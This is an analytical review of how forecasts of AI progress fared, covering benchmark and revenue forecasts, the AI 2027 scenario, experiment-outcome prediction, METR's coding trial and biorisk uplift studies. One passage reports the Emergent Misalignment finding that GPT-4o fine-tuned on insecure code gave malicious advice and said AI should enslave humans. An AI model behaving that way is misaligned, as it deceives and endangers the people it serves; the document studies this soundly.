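A trend baseline requires at least two comparable scores from before the forecast. Binksmith and colleagues give two for OSWorld, 12.2 per cent in April 2024 and 24.5 per cent at the end of that year. A straight line through them, extended to the end of 2025, gives 43 per cent. An S-shaped curve, which assumes that the odds keep growing at the same rate, gives 54 per cent. The median forecast of 60 per cent was closer than either to the actual result of 72.6 per cent.

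On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.39 and the new version, released four months later, scored 0.61. If scores had kept rising at that rate, they would have reached about 1.38 by the end of 2025. The respondents' median forecast was 1.1 and the actual top score was 1.13, so the median was much more accurate than the linear extrapolation. However, testers ran the top-scoring model on only five of the seven problems.

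On SWE-bench Verified, the trend forecast was one point closer to the actual score than the respondents' forecast. Soon after the survey closed, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a mechanical forecast of 87 per cent for the beginning of 2026. The respondents had forecast 88 per cent.

The respondents did better in those comparisons, but only against rough rules. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and the RE-Bench line depends entirely on how much Anthropic improved one model in four months. For FrontierMath, the only earlier change was a jump from 2 to 24 per cent in a single month, and the survey materials contain no earlier record for Cybench.

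### Why the respondents missed

On Cybench, which tests skill at breaking into computer systems, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and found two likely causes. Many respondents had not extended past trends and had only said that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that their models could help attackers. Metaculus users may have made similar mistakes, since the forecast from a handful of them on the same question in early 2025 was 62.3 per cent, almost exactly the survey's median.

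Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that its coding problems suited reasoning models, that companies were working hard to raise their scores, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90 per cent. But together, all the models it has tested have solved only 87 per cent of the problems, so the median respondent predicted that one system would do slightly better than all of those models combined.

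Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the result, and up to 149 people per question gave a valid one. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81 per cent of the ranges contained the result, from 70 per cent on Cybench to 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. That average is very close to the ideal of 80 per cent, whereas Tetlock's political experts were overconfident. However, five related outcomes from one year can't show whether the ranges would be wide enough in a more surprising year.

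Respondents' long-run expectations for AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Several individuals with strong views did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are only the staff who chose to be named. Their colleague Eli Lifland also took part, but anonymously, because he decided how to resolve the questions and score the answers.

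### Revenue

The respondents made their largest error in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of their 80 per cent ranges contained the result, a smaller share than on any benchmark.

The median forecast was too low by 0.9 doublings, the unit also used for errors about the time horizon. The respondents again easily beat the no-change baseline, which would have been 2.7 doublings too low from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion and 2.2 too low from the corrected value of $6.4 billion.

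The survey's respondents may not have beaten a simple extrapolation of past revenue growth. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she has heard from other sources that AI revenue roughly triples or quadruples every year. Tripling or quadrupling the corrected starting value gives between $19 billion and $26 billion, which is closer to the result than the median forecast was. But she wrote this in early 2026, so her figure may include the growth that respondents were trying to predict.

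Cotra's own forecasts showed the same pattern as the survey's, but more strongly. She expected about $17 billion in revenue and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3 came out. Her results contradict the common view that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's usefulness.

For 2026, she forecast a record of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so a trend baseline would have given 169.5. Like LEAP's forecast of the time horizon, hers almost matches the trend.

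### The expert panel LEAP

LEAP's panel is broader than AI Digest's readership. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities on a new set of questions every month. The experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. Over time, this design should solve the problem of having only one year's outcomes.

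In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast, among other things, the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 per cent, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

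A reader of the institute's article pointed out that this set has only 15 hard problems. Each is worth almost 7 percentage points, so solving a few more raises a model's score sharply. The best models had each solved one problem when the question opened, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts had in effect predicted two correct solutions for 2026 and five for 2030. Their 2026 forecast was still closer to the result than a forecast of no change, which would have been one.

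Several other LEAP forecasts were also too low. The figures below come from the institute, METR and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Median expert | 14 per cent | At least 33 per cent |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32 per cent | 40 per cent by the end of 2025, 94 by September 2026 |
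| 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

Todd says he was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, so most of the others must have missed by more. The corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 cannot explain an error this large, since the score had passed his forecast six months earlier. For LiveCodeBench Pro, he gives a score of 53 per cent at the end of 2025 instead of 33, probably because he used a different set of problems. Both scores are far above the median expert's forecast and his own, which was 23.

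Like Alexander's early count of milestones, the table can show which forecasts were too low but not yet which were too high. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high, but he can't check it until the year is over. Only one question in the table has passed its deadline, the one about work tasks, and the forecasters missed by less than two percentage points.

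Experts and superforecasters give similar answers on most questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. When they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. That made their forecasts more accurate on the XPT's AI questions, and it should do so again on benchmarks where scores have already passed both groups' forecasts.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

In October 2026, Todd compared the main groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggested that anyone who had expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well".

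The order of the first groups is consistent with the XPT and LEAP, but the evidence about company leaders is much weaker. Panel members all answer the same questions with numerical forecasts, whereas leaders choose what to predict, often in terms too vague to score, and journalists repeat their most striking claims. Todd also worked out his correction after seeing what happened. A window of six to eighteen months allows a forecast to be wrong by a factor of three and still count as a success.

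The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it contains many numbers. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of its speed. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026, after a preliminary look at more data. A development that the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months at the first speed and 16 months at the second.

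OpenAI's valuation, for example, grew at about a third of the predicted speed. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted that leading companies would be worth $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months to reach that figure, in October. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year when the scenario had $18 billion.

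The scenario forecast a rise from 72 to 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. The scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. Forecasting no change was hard to beat over a few months, although it did worse than random numbers over a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depended on how they combined the predictions. They combined them within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Equal weighting would have made their scenario look better, but they consider it the worse method, so vanity can't explain their choice.

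Other choices are harder for outsiders to check. The graph of time horizons that accompanied the scenario contained an error. Actual progress was 66 per cent as fast as on that graph, but 104 per cent as fast as in the model the graph should have shown. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research depends on the two men's own estimates, which they have since lowered. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong objected that no one can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

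The percentage also doesn't show whether the scenario was more accurate than a simple rule. A forecast of no change has a speed of zero, and a cautious trend might be wrong by as much in the other direction. The authors' predictions and verdicts are in a public spreadsheet, so someone else could add those comparisons.

### Are forecasters always too slow?

Todd writes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over those 18 months. Most benchmark forecasts made since 2021, including those in the XPT, were also too low, but there were exceptions. The AI Digest respondents were too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on RE-Bench. Metaculus users were too high on MATH in 2023. Cotra and *AI 2027* both predicted fast progress and were too high on several measures of capability. Forecasters who follow AI closely and expect it to change the world soon have made errors in both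 directions, while broader panels have mostly been too low.

Outside benchmarks, forecasters have often expected too much, overestimating the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. The clearest exception is revenue, which they underestimated in both AI Digest's survey and LEAP. In Steinhardt's first round, progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, a test on altered images that measured how reliable models were rather than how capable.

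If forecasters underestimated scores by a consistent amount, adding that amount to every forecast would make the forecasts more accurate. On the four percentage benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, adding 10 points to every median would have reduced the average error from 10.1 to 9.8 points, and no other fixed addition would have reduced it further. Smaller errors on Cybench and OSWorld would have been almost offset by larger errors on the other two benchmarks. In Steinhardt's first round, adding 10 points would have reduced the average error from 13.5 to 12.4 points.

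Forecasters also learn from surprises. The Metaculus crowd raised its forecasts after MATH scores jumped in 2022, and respondents to AI Digest's survey raised theirs for FrontierMath after o3 was announced. Both groups ended up slightly too high. Anyone who raises a forecast to offset forecasters' caution will overshoot if the forecasters have already done so themselves.

Todd explains his own errors more specifically. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older, slower trend would return, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so he was too low on several questions at once. Choosing a middle forecast was a reasonable response to that uncertainty. If the slower trend had returned, the same forecasts would have been too high, and people would now be criticizing forecasters for overestimating progress.

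He also made an arithmetic mistake that other people probably made too. He treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as similar to a rise from 10 to 12, when it is closer to a rise from 10 to 20. Forecasters who think in percentage points in effect extend a straight line, which gives lower forecasts than an S-shaped curve on new, hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath.

The median expert in LEAP forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours, which is what the slower trend of doubling every seven months gives by itself. By the spring of 2026, METR had published evidence of the faster trend, doubling every four months. A forecast halfway between the two trends would have been about 4.7 hours, so splitting the difference does not explain the median forecast.

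## Predicting the results of AI experiments

Yearly benchmark forecasts produce few independent outcomes, and optimistic forecasters can score as well as insightful ones. Predicting experiments is a better test because the results arrive soon, the options are fixed beforehand, and the score of a forecaster who knows nothing is easy to work out. Random guesses about which of two methods works better are right half the time. For predictions of how much difference a tool makes, the obvious baseline is "no effect", which is the no-change baseline applied to an experiment.

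### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 test pairs of research ideas from conference papers. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules). Both ideas in a pair came from results in the same paper, since different papers often test under different conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

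For a comparison with people, the team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language processing, and tested them on 45 pairs of ideas. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. The researchers read summaries that left out the results and spent about nine minutes on each answer. The team discarded three answers from people who had already read about both ideas, which left 222.

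The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent). The team's system was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4 per cent) and on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585 pairs. It combined a search of older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 other pairs.

With 45 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 35 to 63 per cent for the experts and 50 to 77 per cent for the system. A panel with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would score at least as badly as the experts did about one time in twelve. The system's lead over the experts could also be due to chance. Two equally accurate forecasters who made their mistakes independently would differ by at least seven pairs, in either direction, about one time in five.

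Wen and colleagues also give a "ceiling" of 60 per cent for human performance, which counts only the most accurate researcher on each topic. But they chose those researchers using the same answers they then scored. The 60 per cent is no evidence of skill, because if all 25 researchers had answered nine pairs per topic by tossing a coin, choosing the best of each group of five this way would have given about 69 per cent.

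The random baseline was different for the language models. Each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25 per cent on average, while picking one idea at random and keeping that choice in both orders would score 50 per cent. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, which Wen and colleagues' description, "no better than random guessing", fits only under the second baseline.

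### Were the pairs unusually hard?

The 45 pairs were probably harder than the rest. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset, and their system did worse on them than on the full set. If these pairs had been as easy for the system as the others, it would have had only about a 1 in 26 chance of getting 29 or fewer right.

Taking pairs from published papers could make the task harder or easier. Researchers rarely publish an idea that everyone expects to fail, or compare their own method with one. The pairs therefore leave out many choices that an expert would get right, much as Tetlock left out his "dumb questions". But researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the older ones, so a judge who always picked the newer-looking idea might do well without understanding either. Dropping ties also removed the closest contests, which should make the task easier. The experts'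 score is evidence that researchers struggle to choose between ideas good enough to appear in a paper, but it doesn't show that they can't tell good ideas from bad.

The team also tested its system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours trying out each idea. The system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Always betting against the new idea would have done equally well if 21 of the 33 had failed.

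*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) used a far larger set of 18,438 comparisons between solutions to machine-learning problems. A rule that always chose the more complex solution was right 50.8 per cent of the time, while two language models without special training scored 58.8 and 61.5 per cent. The models had a small but real advantage over chance, though no human experts judged these comparisons.

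### A trial of AI coding tools

For METR's 2025 trial, forecasters predicted the size of an effect instead of picking a winner. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks from those projects. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

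Experts in economics and machine learning read a detailed description of the trial and forecast its result. The developers forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use it (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent).

| Forecaster | Forecast change in working time | Error in percentage points |
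|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39 per cent | 58 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38 per cent | 57 |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24 per cent | 43 |
| The developers, looking back afterwards | −20 per cent | 39 |
| "No effect" | 0 | 19 |

The experts' errors were about three times as large as the error from forecasting "no effect", and that forecast would have been more accurate than every group's for any true value in the interval. Becker and colleagues had also offered most of the experts up to $50, depending on accuracy. On that scale, someone who forecast a 39 per cent saving earned about $18, while someone who forecast no effect would have earned about $49.

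The experts had reasons to be optimistic. The developers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so "no effect" must have looked close to the worst possible result. A slowdown was possible only if the developers misjudged when the tools were useful, and they evidently did, since they still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Earlier research also suggested that AI would help. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments on coding tasks that found speed-ups of 56 and 21 per cent. Their average, 38.5 per cent, is almost exactly what the experts forecast, so a base-rate baseline based on them would have been about as wrong as the experts were.

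The developers knew more than their average error suggests. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time, so they had some idea of where it would help. In probability-scoring terms, they could discriminate between tasks but were badly calibrated about the tools' effect.

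The trial provides only one outcome for testing forecasts, no matter how many people made them. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from the trial's developers, who knew the large, mature projects they worked on unusually well.

### The same forecasts against newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut working time by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers the estimate was a 4 per cent cut, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Here is how the original forecasts would have done against these results:

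| Forecaster | Error for returning developers | Error for new developers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | 21 | 35 |
| Machine-learning experts | 20 | 34 |
| The original developers | 6 | 20 |
| "No effect" | 18 | 4 |

The forecasts look better than they did in 2025, but only the developers' forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no effect, and only for the returning group. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a saving of 6 per cent across the whole sample, again much closer to zero than to the experts' forecasts.

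METR considers its new data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. The experts' forecasts would be more accurate than a forecast of no effect if the true saving were above about 19 per cent, which these data can't rule out.

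The experts were forecasting the effect of early-2025 tools, so a forecast that came true only for later tools would still be wrong about the timing. A scorer who allows the experts an extra year should compare them with a baseline that has also had the chance to update.

### When "no effect" is the wrong answer

*Emergent Misalignment* describes another case from 2025, in which training had an effect that surprised researchers. A team trained the model GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

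Before publishing their paper on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. Evans says in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the results were not what these researchers had expected. A naive forecast that training on bad code would have no effect on a model's other behavior would have been just as wrong. When the paper came out, several people on Twitter said the result was obvious, which shows why it helps to record forecasts in advance.

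The survey is weak evidence about how well researchers forecast in general. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans calls it a "little survey". Researchers also have more reason to run and publicise such a survey when they have found something strange, so a collection of such surveys would make experts look worse at forecasting than they are.

A fairer test of the "no effect" baseline needs many experiments, chosen without regard to how surprising their results were. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports such a test. Language models forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, using only the plans that researchers had registered beforehand, and their forecasts were much more accurate than always predicting zero. The baseline's success in METR's trial may therefore not generalize to other experiments.

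Similar tests now exist for AI experiments, although the forecasters are also language models. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. The models predicted the direction correctly for 69 to 82 per cent of the changes. This was probably easier than choosing between published ideas, because the models that proposed the changes were told to make the score worse in half the cases.

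Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, predicted about 6 points of change for every 10 by which a score really changed. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of the changes, but a forecaster who is unsure which changes will be large should predict smaller ones. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with that much knowledge would have predicted only 4.9 points for every 10, so by that standard Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too large. Well-calibrated human forecasters will also look too cautious if they are judged only on the largest surprises.

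Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, each from a series in which a person or a model was trying to improve a score. They measured errors relative to the usual change between one experiment and the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.61, and predicting that it would match the best so far gave 0.56. They also estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because rerunning the same experiment gives a somewhat different result. The models' error was about halfway between 0.61 and this minimum.

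Experts do badly on paired choices outside AI research too. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), specialists guessed which version of a web page had done better in real tests and were right 48.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 specialists was right on 24 out of 50. These results resemble Wen's, which suggests that such choices may be hard in any field because only plausible options get tested.

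### From picking winners to forecasting progress

Asking experts which of two AI methods will work better can separate insight from optimism, which is hard to do with forecasts of yearly trends such as those in the XPT. Optimism about AI doesn't help experts choose, because it applies to both methods, and there is no past trend to extend. Wen's experts had only their understanding of what makes a method work, and it gave them no visible advantage on those 45 pairs.

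A researcher who can't predict which ideas will work may still be able to forecast progress as a whole, because the field can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. If laboratories test twenty unrelated ideas and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. To forecast that, a researcher needs to know how often ideas succeed and how many people will try, but not which idea will work. The 2016 survey fits this pattern, since its respondents judged the overall pace well but showed little sign of knowing which milestones would come first.

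In paired choices, an idea that wins by a tenth of a point also counts the same as one that doubles the score, though a few large gains may matter more to progress than hundreds of small ones. Comparisons within one paper usually leave out the effect of spending ten times as much on computing, so someone who chose perfectly between methods could still forecast next year's benchmark scores badly by misjudging how much companies will spend.

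Forecasts of a tool's usefulness don't carry over easily to benchmark performance either. Machine-learning experts greatly overestimated how much coding tools would help developers in METR's trial, while most broad panels underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. These were different people answering different questions, but the two errors are compatible because a model can improve quickly at self-contained problems and still slow down a developer who has knowledge of a million-line codebase that the model lacks.

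## Forecasts of AI risks

Forecasts of AI risk also have to account for the gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it, because harm depends on both. A scorer can check some of these forecasts within a year but may never be able to check others, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked how likely OpenAI was to raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. OpenAI's scale had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts for the three questions that had an answer. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year.)

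| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60 per cent | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30 per cent | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65 per cent | Yes | 0.12 |

The respondents' Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. The no-change baseline scores 1.0, the worst possible.

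Three questions are far too few to show whether the respondents could forecast better than chance. If their median on the second question had been 32 per cent instead of 30, they would have beaten the 50 per cent rule. They would also have beaten it, with a score of 0.233, if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its level unchanged. Even if all three medians had been the true probabilities and the questions were independent, there would have been a 12 per cent chance of all three levels rising. The true figure is probably higher, since one strong model can raise several levels at once.

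The outcomes are also a company's decisions, not measurements of harm. OpenAI wrote the definitions and chose the levels, so respondents had to forecast its judgment as well as its models. Some expected OpenAI to avoid announcing a higher risk, but a cautious company might raise a level before it was sure the change was warranted.

The definition of "high" mattered a lot in the biological and chemical question. A model could reach that level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training much better help in creating a weapon. Many respondents argued that AI was unlikely to help invent anything truly new. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong about help for beginners, which was enough for a model to reach "high". In its view, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard for helping beginners.

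### A virology test passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

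The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked participants to forecast again, supposing that AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent.

One person could consistently give both figures only if she thought the capability was unlikely to arrive by early 2026. If she gave it a 50 per cent chance by then, her overall risk would be at least half of 1.5 per cent, or 0.75 per cent. An overall risk of 0.3 per cent allows at most a 20 per cent chance. Most participants did expect AI to reach this level only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best team by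 April 2025. Experts and superforecasters both predicted this at least five years too late, though a forecast of no change would also have been wrong.

Nobody can score the 1.5 per cent forecast itself any time soon, because ten years without such an epidemic would hardly favour it over a forecast of 0.3 per cent. The chance of ten such years is 86 per cent if the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent, and 97 per cent if it is 0.3 per cent. There might also be no epidemic because people had acted on the warning. Experts who imagined AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. They lowered this to 0.4 per cent if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaking and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

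An analyst can at least compare the estimate with one reached in another way. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgment and base rates in a simple model, and concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This assumes that AI enables another 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also gives worrying results. The sixfold rise is close to the experts' fivefold one, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rest partly on expert opinion.

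### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people achieved with a model's help, whereas the virology test measures how well a model answers questions. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

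The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got somewhat further through the steps of each task, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

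In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted for the core tasks. The table also includes the success rates that Hong's team assumed when planning the trial.

| Forecaster | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 per cent | 16 per cent | 2.0 |
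| Virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12 per cent | 27 per cent | 2.3 |
| Hong's team | 18.8 per cent | 40.4 per cent | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent | 0.8 |

As in METR's trial of coding tools, a forecast of "no effect" would have been more accurate than everyone in the table. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest off, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

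The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do in a laboratory, perhaps because they forgot how hard their work is for a novice. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is less than the superforecasters expected and close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. Ratios of group medians are rough, but this one suggests that the virologists may have had a reasonable idea of how much AI helps.

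A model can do very well on a capability test and still make little difference to how well beginners do in a trial. Experts write the test's questions in technical language, and the score depends only on the answer. A beginner has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Hong's participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

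Suppose success requires both knowing what to do and having the skill to do it. AI raises the chance of knowing from 50 to 90 per cent, while the chance of having the skill stays at 10 per cent. A test of knowledge would show a large improvement, but the success rate would rise only from 5 to 9 per cent. In a trial the size of Hong's, that would mean about four successes without AI and seven with it, and chance variation could easily hide a difference that small.

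Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on the test but overestimated how much it would help people in the trial. Epoch AI cites a study in which biologists and superforecasters greatly underestimated "uplift", the extra ability AI gives a person. If Epoch AI means the virology result, that result measured the model's own answers rather than uplift. The trial did measure uplift, but only with models from mid-2025, so it can't show whether a later model warranted OpenAI's higher risk level.

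Learning the trial's result changed respondents' views of the danger only slightly. Before the result, the median respondent gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

The later survey's starting figure of 0.3 per cent is odd because it matches the experts' baseline in the earlier study, even though AI had passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 per cent before the later survey. The two surveys had different samples, but the later one defined an outbreak more broadly, which should have raised its figure. Perhaps many respondents hadn't heard about the test, or people revise their forecasts less when something happens than they say they will. Either way, conditional forecasts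 are a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once the condition is met.

### Extinction has no useful baseline

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median domain expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000.

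The baselines that work for benchmarks are of little use here. A forecast of no change gives extinction a probability of zero, and it will look perfect for as long as anyone is alive to score it. Always saying 50 per cent ignores everything people know about the world, and there is no series of past values to extend. That leaves the base rate. Laplace's rule of succession can turn any record without an extinction into a probability for the 75 years from 2026 to 2100:

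| Record | Years without extinction | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Since ChatGPT | 3 | 95 per cent |
| Since AI research began | 70 | 51 per cent |
| Since modern humans appeared | 200,000 | 0.04 per cent |

None of these records suits the question. For most of the 70 years of AI research, no AI system could have threatened humanity, so those years are weak evidence about the systems of 2050. The rule also starts by assuming that every yearly probability of extinction is equally likely, which implies a very high risk, and 70 years is too short to outweigh that assumption. The 200,000 years do outweigh it, but nearly all of them passed before computers existed. Besides, people can only ever observe a record without extinction, because nobody would survive to observe one that included it.

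The base rate calculated from human history and the one calculated from AI research differ by a factor of more than 1,300, and both groups' forecasts lie between them. Saying that a forecast beats or loses to the base rate therefore has no clear meaning. Choosing which record to use also requires most of the judgment that a baseline is meant to avoid.

Experts and superforecasters gave more similar forecasts when there was a relevant historical record. Astral Codex Ten's estimate, based on past centuries, is that a major natural plague has about a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2100. Both groups gave lower figures, which is reasonable given modern medicine. The experts said 8 per cent and the superforecasters 4 per cent, a twofold difference, compared with an eightfold difference for extinction by AI.

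The way the organisers asked for such small probabilities may also have affected the answers, as it did dramatically in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. An employee commenting on the institute's announcement of the tournament thought the format probably mattered less to experts and superforecasters. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be very large. Changing one group's answers by a factor of eight would be enough to account for the whole gap.

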